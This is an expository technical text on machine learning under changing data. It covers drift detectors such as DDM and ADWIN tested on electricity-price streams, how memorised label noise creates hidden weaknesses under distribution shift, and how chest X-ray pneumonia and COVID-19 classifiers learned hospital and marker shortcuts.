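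Gama and colleagues' Drift Detection Method (DDM), from 2004, monitors the learner's error rate. Let pᵢ be the share of wrong answers among the learner's first i predictions, and sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i) the standard deviation of that share. DDM stores the values of pᵢ and sᵢ from the point where their sum was lowest as p_min and s_min. If pᵢ + sᵢ later reaches p_min + 2s_min, DDM issues a warning and starts saving examples. If it reaches p_min + 3s_min, DDM declares drift and replaces the model with one trained only on the examples since the warning. If the error rate falls back after a warning, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the old model.

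Suppose a model has made 1,000 predictions with 15% wrong, its lowest error rate so far, and then the market changes so that half its predictions are wrong. On average, DDM gives a warning after about 33 more predictions and declares drift after about 69, which is nearly a day and a half in half-hourly data. If the model had made 10,000 predictions before the change, DDM would take about 208 predictions to declare drift, or more than four days. The delay grows because DDM calculates the error rate over the model's whole history, so new errors raise it more slowly when that history is longer.

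The ADWIN (adaptive windowing) method avoids this dilution. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users don't have to guess how fast their data change. ADWIN repeatedly splits its window into an older and a newer part and compares their averages. When the averages differ by more than chance could plausibly explain, it drops the older part.

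ADWIN decides whether chance could explain a difference in error rates by using a Hoeffding bound, a limit on how far averages of independent observations are likely to stray from their expected values. With 500 predictions in each part and no real change, the probability that the two error rates differ by ten percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%. With 50 in each part, the same bound gives no useful limit. A small change therefore takes many examples to distinguish from chance, and a brief one may end before enough have arrived. Because ADWIN tests many splits, it must also require stronger evidence at each one.

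Both methods treat errors as independent, but errors in data like these can come in runs. If a learner's errors came in blocks of six, the true standard deviation would be about 2.4 times the one DDM calculates. DDM's limit of three standard deviations would then be little more than one true standard deviation, and false alarms would be common. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, add that a new pattern must stay stable for some time before a detector can distinguish it from noise. They also describe EDDM, a variant of DDM that measures the distance between successive errors. It is better at catching gradual change, but is sensitive to noise and more prone to false alarms.

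A false alarm makes the program discard good data. In the price example, restarting with 5 observations instead of 27 raises the noise variance from 0.04 to 0.2. If the program misses a change, it keeps using the old answers, and the error persists until somebody replaces the model or enough new data outweigh the old.

Gama and colleagues tested DDM with a decision tree on the last day and the last week of the electricity records. On the last day's 48 half-hours, the tree made 9 errors when trained on all earlier data, 6 when trained on the last year, and 5 when DDM chose the training data. DDM therefore made only one fewer error than training on the last year. The last week, with 336 half-hours, is better evidence. The tree made 79 errors when trained on all earlier data, 83 when trained on the last year, and 67 with DDM. Gama and colleagues also used the test answers to search for the best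 training period, and the best one they found gave 64 errors.

### Detectors that use only inputs

DDM needs the correct answer soon after each prediction. In many applications the answer arrives late or never, so other detectors compare only the inputs from an older window with those from a recent one. According to Khan and Sadaoui, these detectors need no labels and can detect changes that have not yet affected accuracy.

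These detectors cannot detect every harmful change. The probability of seeing an input together with an answer is the probability of the input times the probability of the answer given that input. If only the second factor changes, the old and recent inputs come from the same distribution, so comparing them cannot reveal the change, no matter how many inputs there are. Souza and colleagues therefore call this kind of drift impossible to detect without labels.

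One of Gama and colleagues' artificial datasets has this form. The inputs are points spread evenly over a square, and a curve separates the positive points from the negative ones. Halfway through, all the labels reverse while the points stay evenly spread. A neural network ends with an error rate of 48.9% without a detector and 1.9% with DDM, which uses the labels. A detector that compared only the points could not detect this change.

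Something similar would happen in the electricity market if the same demand at the same hour began to produce a different price. NSW Treasury records that a national wholesale market covering the eastern seaboard opened on 13 December 1998, eight days after the dataset's last record. If a model trained on the dataset had been used in the newly organised market, its inputs would still have included familiar hours and days of the week. Neither a test on the old records nor a detector that compared only those features would have revealed any effect on its accuracy.

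Input-only detectors can also raise alarms about changes that do not matter. For example, Souza and colleagues note that a detector may find a change in water temperature that is too small to affect the behaviour of fish. They add that any two separate windows differ if one feature always increases. The date in the electricity records is such a feature.

An exception is change that passes through intermediate stages. If two groups of inputs slowly exchange places, their first and last positions may look identical, but a program that follows them step by step can still tell which group is which. Souza and colleagues cite methods that do this without new labels. These methods need windows close enough together to detect the movement, so they would fail if the exchange were sudden.

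### Detectors against simple alternatives

In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) tested whether drift detectors are worth using. They ran the test on 11 data streams, each with 1,600 to 581,012 records. Besides Electricity, the streams covered forest types, two sets of insect recordings, typing rhythms, internet use in Luxembourg, daily weather, ozone levels, pictures of buildings near Venice's Rialto bridge, and two sets called MIRS and Yoga. Every program had to predict each label before training on it.

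Gower-Winter and colleagues used two simple learners: naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent, and a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as examples arrive. The researchers ran each learner alone, with a reset on a fixed schedule, and with five detectors that reset it after an alarm. DDM and ADWIN monitored the learner's errors. The other three, IBDD and two versions of D3, used only its inputs. D3 trains a classifier to tell old inputs from recent ones.

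They also tested random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees. The adaptive random forest uses detectors to replace failing trees, while the aggregated Mondrian forest learns continuously without detectors. Of three ordinary random forests, one was trained once on the first 100 records, one was retrained at intervals on recent records, and one was retrained at intervals on all the records so far. The other methods were a Hoeffding tree that uses a detector to replace its own branches, and two baselines that repeat either the last label or the most common one.

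The table gives some of the results from Gower-Winter and colleagues. The figures are percentages of correct predictions, except in the last column, which gives the median rank across all 11 streams (lower is better).

| Method | Electricity | Insects, sudden change | Insects, incremental change | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last label | 84.8 | 25.0 | 15.9 | 22 |
| Naive Bayes alone | 76.3 | 53.6 | 46.5 | 17 |
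| Naive Bayes, scheduled reset | 86.3 | 54.2 | 39.2 | 12 |
| Naive Bayes with DDM | 82.4 | 61.2 | 52.5 | 14 |
| Naive Bayes with ADWIN | 82.3 | 63.2 | 52.6 | 16 |
| Naive Bayes with D3 (logistic regression) | 82.3 | 58.6 | 44.4 | 15 |
| Naive Bayes with D3 (Hoeffding tree) | 86.6 | 63.7 | 52.4 | 9 |
| Naive Bayes with IBDD | 86.7 | 59.8 | 46.4 | 10 |
| Adaptive random forest | 88.3 | 71.4 | 58.7 | 2 |
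| Aggregated Mondrian forest | 85.0 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 3 |
| Forest retrained on recent records | 81.9 | 69.8 | 58.4 | 4 |
| Forest retrained on all records | 78.2 | 63.2 | 55.0 | 3 |

On Electricity, plain naive Bayes does much worse than repeating the last label. Three of the five detectors raise its accuracy to about 82%, which is still below that baseline. The other two raise it to nearly 87%, but resetting the model every 60 records without a detector does almost as well. With naive Bayes as the learner, scheduled resets beat DDM on nine of the 11 streams.

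Recency is not always a useful measure of similarity. Repeating the last label is the best method on the forest types, at 91.4%, but it scores 0.0% on the Rialto pictures. Each Rialto photograph yields one record for each of ten buildings, so consecutive records do not show the same building.

The adaptive random forest has the best median rank, but it could learn from each label immediately, while the ordinary forests updated only at intervals. When Gower-Winter and colleagues gave both online forests the same delay, an ordinary forest came first on all 11 streams. The forest that used only recent records did best on Electricity and both insect streams, and the one that kept all past records did best on the other eight, so forgetting helped on three streams and hurt on the rest. On Electricity, the delay cut the adaptive forest's accuracy from 88.3% to 81.1%, which suggests that much of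 its advantage there came from having the latest labels.

### Is drift detection ill-posed?

Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that drift detection is ill-posed, meaning that the available data are not enough to determine whether a detector's answer is right. They begin with the choice of window. Suppose a quantity's average rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 steps. A detector that compares the first half with the second finds averages of about 2.5 and 7.5, a difference of 5, although the start and the end differ by 10. If it splits the window near one end, it measures that end well and the other badly, and the difference is still about 5. When the change is sudden, the detector measures both sides well only if it splits the window at the moment of change, which is unknown.

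They also point out that real data streams seldom come with the true dates of change, so nobody can check whether an alarm was correct. Researchers usually measure the learner's accuracy instead, and infer that the detector works if accuracy improves. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this a fallacy, because a learner can also improve by retraining more often on recent data. They add that an alarm alone does not show what changed or whether the change matters.

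Žliobaitė showed the problem with judging methods by their accuracy on Electricity. She considered a program that ignores all inputs, predicts the most common label since its last reset, and resets at random. With no resets it is right 58% of the time. Its accuracy rises as it resets more often, even though the resets have nothing to do with drift, and reaches 85% when it resets after every record and so just repeats the last label. She also collected 17 published results on the dataset, and 11 of them were less accurate than repeating the last label.

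Apparent drift also depends on the learner. Gama and colleagues' error curve for Electricity shows several abrupt rises. *Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025) reports an error curve for a continuously adapting model on the same records. That curve has no abrupt rises and settles near 14.6%, about the error rate of always predicting the previous label. In *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018), a simulated boundary between two classes rotates at a constant speed, and the learner's error falls throughout as its estimate catches up. An error-based detector would have no rise to detect, even though the drift never stops.

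The argument from windows is weaker than the argument from missing dates. Every statistical estimate depends on its sample, but that does not make the underlying question meaningless. Whether two windows have the same expected error rate is a well-defined question, and Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on how often ADWIN reports a difference that isn't there or misses one that is. But the data may not be enough to determine when the market changed, or whether a single alarm reflects a real event.

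Even without the dates of real changes, designers of detectors can estimate how many alarms are genuine by fixing the rate of false alarms in advance. A detector that raises about one false alarm in 5,000 observations should raise about nine on the Electricity records, so if it raised a hundred alarms, most would be genuine, though nobody could say which. This estimate fails if errors come in runs, because the real rate of false alarms is then higher than planned. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (2012) reports that detection improved accuracy on Electricity, but leaves open whether the detector was catching sudden changes or the accumulation of gradual drift.

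The insect streams offer more direct evidence for detectors, because Souza and colleagues built them with controlled changes of known type and timing. DDM and ADWIN raised the accuracy of naive Bayes by between 6 and 10 percentage points. Scheduled resets raised it by less than one point on the stream with sudden changes and lowered it by seven on the stream with incremental change. The resets came every 60 records, which left only about ten records for each of the six classes. A longer interval might have done better, but somebody would have had to guess its length, and a detector is meant to make that unnecessary.

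Gower-Winter and colleagues still want detectors to show where and how the data have changed, so that a user can decide which past records to keep. For someone choosing a method, their results favour trying a good learner with regular retraining before adding a detector. On a stream like Electricity, they also favour comparing both approaches with a baseline that repeats the last label.

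## Noisy labels in digit and satellite images

Nearest-neighbour votes and sliding windows average over several examples, so a few random mistakes in the labels do little harm. Neural networks often lack this protection because developers train them until they reproduce every training label, including the wrong ones. Researchers call this interpolation. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reports an example with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network eventually reproduced nearly all the randomly corrupted labels, however many there were, and its accuracy on correctly labelled test images fell as the corruption increased.

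### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by the error they approach as the number of noisy training examples grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error falls to the Bayes error, catastrophic if the method ends up no better than guessing, and tempered if the error settles in between.

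A weighted average can overfit benignly, meaning that it fits wrong labels exactly but still predicts well on new inputs. Suppose a program averages all its stored labels, and each label's weight grows without limit as the new input gets closer to the stored input it belongs to. At a stored input, that input's own label has infinite weight, so the program reproduces it even if it is wrong. A short distance away, the many correct labels nearby outweigh the wrong one. With a suitable weighting, the area around each wrong label where predictions are wrong shrinks so quickly as examples accumulate that the wrong labels have almost no effect on overall accuracy.

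Copying the single nearest neighbour is tempered, because the program passes on the same share of wrong labels however many examples it stores.

Forcing a polynomial curve through every data point is an example of catastrophic overfitting. Suppose a thermometer in a cold store at a constant 0 °C takes eleven readings at equal intervals, and all are correct except the sixth, which is 1 °C. The polynomial through all eleven readings reaches about 4.9 °C halfway between the first two. With 21 readings and the same error in the middle one, the curve falls to about −1,200 °C halfway between the first two.

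Mallinar and colleagues found that interpolating networks were tempered. They trained image networks to tell animals from vehicles after flipping some of the training labels. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and adding more training images did not remove the effect. In their classification experiments, each extra percentage point of flipped labels eventually added about one point of error, much as it does when a program copies the nearest neighbour's label. They note that their datasets were at most moderate in size and that other tasks might give a different result.

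The error caused by label noise can also depend on the number of dimensions. Mallinar and colleagues showed this for kernel regression, which fits every label with a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples. For one family of bumps, the squared error approaches ασ², where σ² is the variance of the label noise and α measures how strongly the method favours smooth patterns over jagged ones. The Laplace kernel, a sharply pointed bump, has α = (d + 1)/d in d dimensions. Subtracting the unavoidable noise σ² leaves an excess error of σ²/d, which equals the noise variance in one dimension and a tenth of it in ten. With the smoother Gaussian bump, the error grows without limit.

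Almost all proofs of benign overfitting for neural networks require far more dimensions than training examples, according to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026). MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, is far from meeting this requirement, with 784 pixels per image and 60,000 training images. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that even in linear regression, overfitting may be benign for normally distributed data but not for other data.

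All three categories refer to error on inputs from the training distribution, so a method can overfit benignly and still do badly on inputs from other distributions.

### Why rare true cases look like noise

One way to limit any harm from fitting wrong labels is to stop the network from fitting labels that disagree with the general pattern. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that this has a drawback, because some of those labels are correct.

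His argument treats each class as a mixture of many kinds of input. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few kinds are common and very many are rare, so a dataset will contain kinds that appear only once. Some of these turn up about once in every n inputs, where n is the size of the dataset, and others are outliers that will almost never appear again. Learning the label is worthwhile for the first group and nearly useless for the second, but one example of each isn't enough to distinguish them.

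Feldman calls a label memorised if the learner gets it right when the example is in the training set and probably would not if it were removed. His main result puts a price on failing to fit such examples:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (number of one-off examples not fitted)

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind of input that has appeared exactly once. In Feldman's numerical example, there are 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, and the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples, or about 8,500, are then one-offs, meaning the only example of their kind. τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000, or one in 106,000. That is five times the frequency of the rarest kind, so a typical one-off is not exceptionally rare. Each one-off has little effect on the error rate, but a learner that fits none of them has an error rate about seven percentage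 points higher than the best possible rate of about 15%.

The same reasoning applies to examples that may be mislabelled. The learner does best to fit the recorded label of a one-off example if that label is still the most likely answer, although some labels it fits this way will be wrong. If a mislabelled example is surrounded by many correctly labelled examples of the same kind, the learner can infer the right answer from them, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and may do harm.

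The argument assumes that a learner often cannot work out the label of one kind from the others, and some evidence suggests that this is true of real images. Privacy-preserving training limits the influence of any single example, so it prevents memorisation of individual labels. In an experiment Feldman cites, this training reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for ordinary training. The two methods also differ in other ways, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap. In a more direct test, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang looked for memorised training images whose removal made the network fail on particular test images while hardly affecting the rest. They found many pairs of such training and test images, and the two images in each pair looked alike and were fairly unusual.

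### When better models do worse on shifted data

Developers often compare models on held-out data that resemble the training set, and hope that the best one will also do best elsewhere. John Miller and colleagues found some support for this in 2021. They reported that, across many datasets and models, accuracy on familiar data and on shifted data rise together, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that label noise can reverse this pattern.

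Sanyal and colleagues first trained networks to decide whether MNIST digits were less than 5. They flipped a share of the training labels, then coloured the digits so that colour was related to the label. This made colour a shortcut feature, which predicts the answer in training but is not what makes the answer right. Colour went with the label in 35% of cases in one group of training images and 70% in the other. In the shifted test images, it did so in only 10% of cases, and all the labels were correct. The networks had three layers, ranged in width from 16 to 2,048 units, and all fitted their training labels exactly. Networks that did better on familiar images also did better on shifted ones when there was little label noise, but did worse on them when there was more.

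The second experiment used satellite photographs from five classes, such as military facilities. For 90% of the training images, Sanyal and colleagues paired each class with particular geographic regions, so the region became a shortcut. They also corrupted labels with probability 0.5. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other four classes, each would account for 12.5% of the labels, and the true class would still be by far the most common. The shifted test images were taken later than the training images and lacked this pairing.

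Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned more than 400 models from networks already trained on ordinary photographs, varying the architecture, width, learning rate and strength of regularisation (here, a penalty on large weights). Among models that had fitted every noisy label, those more accurate on familiar images tended to be less accurate on shifted ones. Without label noise, the two accuracies rose together. A developer who trained on noisy labels and chose the model most accurate on familiar images would therefore tend to get one of the least accurate on later photographs.

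The positive relation returned, but was weaker, among models that had not fitted all the noisy labels. This comparison shows that exact fitting matters. It doesn't isolate the effect of early stopping, because only some of these models had stopped training early, while others had stronger regularisation or narrower layers.

In the satellite images, the reversal needed both label noise and a shortcut. When Sanyal and colleagues kept the noise but removed the pairing between region and class, accuracy on familiar images was almost unrelated to accuracy on shifted ones. Wrong labels are also rarely as common in practice as in this experiment.

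### How memorised noise becomes a hidden weakness

Sanyal and colleagues explain the reversal with a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. They divide the features into those that determine the correct answer and those irrelevant to it, and assume that the shift changes only the irrelevant ones.

Suppose a program has to recognise wind farms. One feature is +1 if turbines are visible and −1 if they are not. The others measure the brightness of patches of ground, with 0 as the average. Two training photographs show turbines, but somebody has labelled the second "no wind farm". The turbine feature is +1 in both, so no weight on it can give them different answers. To fit both labels, the program must put weight on some patches whose brightness differs between the photographs. Each further labelling mistake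 may require weight on more patches.

Suppose the turbine feature has a weight of 1, and 100 patches have weights of +0.05 or −0.05. In new photographs from the same source, the brightness of each patch varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3. These variations mostly cancel, so together they move the score by only about 0.05 × √100 × 0.3 = 0.15. The turbine feature moves it by 1, so the program makes almost no mistakes and passes an ordinary test.

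Then a new camera makes every patch with a positive weight darker by 0.25 and every patch with a negative weight brighter by 0.25. Each change is smaller than the usual variation between photographs, but all of them lower the score, by a total of 100 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 1.25. The average score for photographs of wind farms falls from 1 to −0.25, and the program misses about 95% of them. It still rejects photographs without turbines, so it is about 52% accurate when half the photographs show wind farms.

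The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of patches.

| Patches with weight | Typical effect of ordinary variation | Effect of the new camera | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 | −0.25 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 0.11 | −0.63 | 100% | 100% |
| 80 | 0.13 | −1.00 | 100% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.15 | −1.25 | 100% | 52% |
| 200 | 0.21 | −2.50 | 100% | 50% |

Ordinary variation grows with the square root of the number of patches, while a shift that consistently opposes the weights grows in proportion to the number of patches. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) describes a related effect in linear regression, where replacing one noisy training example can change the fitted model noticeably, but mostly in directions that add little to its average error.

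The theorem by Sanyal and colleagues makes the third step precise. For an input with a positive score, the probability that the shift turns the score negative or zero is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²)

Here m is the number of irrelevant features with nonzero weight, and τ and M are the smallest and largest sizes of those weights. γ is the average distance the shift moves these features against their weights, with larger weights counting more. C is the largest positive score before the shift, and σ now limits how much the shift varies in each feature. The theorem applies only if C is at most mτγ, so that the shift is large enough to overcome the score. For the wind farms, take m = 100, τ = M = 0.05, γ = 0.25, σ = 0.1 and C = 1, which ignores the ordinary variation. Then Γ = 12.5, and the shift almost certainly reverses the answer. With fewer than 80 patches, the theorem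 does not apply.

Sanyal and colleagues also simulated a linear classifier with 300 features, only one of which mattered, and flipped 20% of the training labels. As the training set grew, the classifier put larger weights on more of the irrelevant features. Its accuracy rose on familiar data but fell on shifted data. Without flipped labels, both rose. A larger dataset with the same noise rate contains more wrong labels, and in this simulation their effect on the irrelevant weights accumulated. In the image experiments they varied the models instead of the amount of data, so the evidence that adding noisy data lowers accuracy on shifted data comes only from the linear simulation.

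The weakest part of the argument is its assumption about the direction of the shift. In the simulation, the researchers moved each irrelevant feature against the sign of its learned weight, but there is no reason to expect a real change of camera to do this. If the new camera darkened every patch by 0.25 and the weights had random signs, the total effect would typically be about 0.125, too small to matter. The simulation also showed that the reversal was strongest when the shift directly opposed the weights and faded as the angle between them approached a right angle. Sanyal and colleagues reply that an exact right angle is unlikely and that partial opposition is enough. But with many features, a shift in a random direction is usually almost at right angles to the weights.

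A shortcut could give the shift a direction that opposes the weights. If most wind farms in the training set were in one region, many features of its soil and vegetation would be associated with the label "wind farm", and they would all change together in photographs from elsewhere. This would fit the satellite experiment, where nobody chose the shift to oppose the weights and the reversal disappeared when the regional pairing did.

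The proof also has a gap. Sanyal and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, fitting noisy labels makes at least one irrelevant weight large. But the theorem requires every nonzero irrelevant weight to exceed some minimum, and they support that assumption only with simulations.

### How common the reversal is

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) also used coloured digits, but found that more data helped. With ordinary training, accuracy on shifted images rose from 69.0% with 500 training examples to 90.0% with 2,000. A model that saw the digits only in grey reached 93.0%, which means few of the test labels can have been wrong. If the training labels were about as clean, the result agrees with what Sanyal and colleagues found at low noise.

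Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, looked for the effect on standard benchmarks. Their analysis shows that label noise makes ordinary training rely more on shortcuts, and that some methods designed for shifted data resist this. This resistance improved accuracy in synthetic experiments but not consistently on real images. Qiao and Low suggest that shortcuts may do less damage in practice than in constructed examples.

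Benchmark averages may also hide the damage. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched several widely used shifted test sets and found coherent groups of images, sometimes more than half of a test set, on which models that were more accurate on familiar data tended to be less accurate. A deliberate search will find some such groups by chance, so their size and coherence are stronger evidence than their existence. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* likewise argues that familiar and shifted accuracy rise together on many benchmarks because the shifts don't make the shortcuts harmful. On this view, a benchmark average can't show that a model is safe from a particular shift, with or without label noise.

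### Filtering, stopping early and relabelling

Deleting every example that looks wrong from a noisy dataset also deletes rare true cases, as editing did with the cartons from the chiller drawer. Fitting every label keeps those cases, but it can make the model sensitive to irrelevant features in ways that ordinary tests do not show.

The two dangers do not always apply to the same examples. When a mislabelled example has many similar neighbours, the right answer is easy to infer and deleting the example does little harm. Isolated examples are the hardest, but which examples count as isolated depends on the similarity measure, which may itself rely on a shortcut.

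Early stopping ends training before the network has fitted the wrong labels. It can work because networks often learn the general pattern first. Mallinar and colleagues trained a network to learn a constant value of 1 from labels with random noise added. Its test error came close to the best possible early on, then rose once the network began to fit the noise. Networks that learned to tell the house numbers 0 and 1 apart also came close to benign behaviour when training stopped at the best moment. A developer has to find that moment with held-out data. If those data resemble the training set, the developer can't use them to detect a weakness that appears only after a shift. Stopping early may also leave some correctly labelled one-off cases unlearned, and Feldman calculated how much this raises the error.

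Regularisation has similar limits. In the linear simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, a stronger penalty on weights improved accuracy on both familiar and shifted data. But at every penalty strength they tried, training on larger noisy datasets still gave lower accuracy on shifted data than training on smaller ones.

Other methods try to identify the wrong labels during training. In Co-Teaching, two networks train side by side, each on the examples that the other fits most easily. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) tested such methods on label mistakes caused by corrupting the examples. At high noise rates, Co-Teaching did poorly while ordinary training remained fairly stable, so success on one kind of noise did not carry over to another.

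The harm also depends on the kind of mistake. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) measured this for a network that sorts text into twelve topics. Accuracy fell by 2.0 percentage points for every 10% of labels corrupted at random, but by 3.7 points when the corruption swapped easily confused topics. Most of these figures come from single training runs, though it is unsurprising that consistent mistakes did more harm than random ones.

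Relabelling keeps the suspicious examples and has a person or another model check them. This preserves rare true cases if the second labeller recognises them. But the second labeller also makes mistakes, and may repeat those of the first. In the same study of topics, an independent language model's labels differed from the reference labels on 3.5% of held-out items.

It would help to know which unusual examples are genuine. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticise much research for treating rare true cases and errors as one category. They say an example is more likely to be rare but genuine if separately trained models tend to agree about it and small adversarial changes to the input rarely alter their answers. These checks use more information than the single label in Feldman's argument, so they can sometimes separate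 cases that he treats as indistinguishable. However, the models' agreement may be misleading if they all rely on the same shortcut.

A developer also can't assume that a network trained to cope with noisy labels will flag unfamiliar inputs. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found that methods for noisy labels can raise accuracy without making unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. The networks had low confidence in most of the familiar images they misclassified, and their scores for these images overlapped with their scores for unfamiliar ones.

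Comparing examples from different sources is a more promising approach. *Noise-Aware Generalization* describes a method that looks for wrong labels by comparing images across domains, such as separate photograph collections. On VLCS, a benchmark of four collections, it reached 95.4% accuracy on familiar images and 89.0% on shifted ones, compared with 88.5% and 84.6% for ordinary training. An existing method for noisy labels scored slightly below ordinary training on both. The cross-domain approach needs training data from several sources, and a rare but correctly labelled example that occurs in only one of them could still look mislabelled.

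## Chest X-ray classifiers in a new hospital

Training data from several sources can help a developer find wrong labels, but pooling the sources can create a shortcut. An X-ray carries traces of the hospital that produced it. If one hospital has a much higher proportion of sick patients than another, those traces predict disease in the pooled data, and a network can learn them instead of signs of the disease.

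### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital, and 3,807 from a network run by Indiana University. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia using images from NIH, Mount Sinai, or both, and tested them on new patients.

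They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
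| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained on images from one hospital did worse at the other training hospital than at its own. The network trained on images from both scored 0.931 on the pooled test images, but at each hospital separately it did only about as well as the network trained on that hospital's images alone.

The pooled score is higher because it includes comparisons between patients at different hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images but only 1.2% of NIH's, so about 91% of the pneumonia images in the two collections came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. Zech and colleagues tried a rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, and it had an AUC of 0.861. Within one hospital, the rule could not distinguish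 patients with pneumonia from those without it, because it would give every patient the same score.

The 0.931 therefore greatly overstated how well the network would perform in a new hospital. Its 0.815 at Indiana was still the best result of the three networks, so there is no sign that pooling did harm there. The comparison is imprecise, because only 39 of Indiana's images showed pneumonia and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

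### How a network recognises a hospital

A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was correct for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of Indiana images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, which differs between hospitals. The network could also identify the hospital without the token. When Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, about 36 regions per image, on average, were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that scanning procedures, image processing and file compression leave traces.

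Training and using a classifier at a single hospital does not necessarily avoid the problem. Another network identified without error whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had inverted colours.

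To test whether unequal disease rates encourage the shortcut, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied each hospital's share of the cases.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
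| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more unequal the rates, the better a network scored on new patients from the training hospitals. But at Indiana, all four unbalanced networks scored below the balanced one. These differences are within the wide margins of error, but the inflated scores at the training hospitals are well established.

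### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected the disease very accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks to find out what they had learned. Like the earlier groups, the researchers took their training images from two unrelated sources. The COVID-19 images came from an online collection of 408 X-rays, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and the images without COVID-19 came from the NIH's collection of 112,120 X-rays.

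In data like these, any systematic difference between the sources coincides with the diagnosis. Janizek explained in an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a system can then "just learn to recognize datasets". The training data do not determine whether the network should use the disease or the source. The same ambiguity affects agents whose training always pairs two features.

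DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset from sources that were more similar to each other, with both the COVID-19 images and the negative images coming from the Valencia region of Spain. They report that networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on the second dataset. Networks trained on the second dataset had an AUC of 0.995 on new images from its sources and 0.70 on the first dataset. Both sets of networks lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing when tested on the other dataset.

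Taking data from one region did not remove the differences between sources. In the Spanish data, 58.1% of the COVID-19 images were front-to-back views, compared with 4.7% of the negative ones. Technicians often use this view for patients who are too ill to stand, so a network could score well by recognising the view.

To find out what the networks used, the researchers first made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows and the edges of the picture. The researchers then trained image-generating networks to make COVID-19-negative X-rays look positive, and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but they also altered markers and borders.

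Finally, DeGrave and colleagues edited images by hand. In one COVID-19 image, they replaced the side marker with one from a COVID-19-negative image, and the network's estimate of the odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280. This effect was significantly larger than that of swapping random patches of the same size. The original estimate was so high that the network still gave a probability of about 99% after the swap, so the marker was only one of the features it used.

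They also tested other explanations. Simpler models lost as much accuracy on the other dataset. The loss remained when they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so infected patients whose lungs looked normal were not the only cause.

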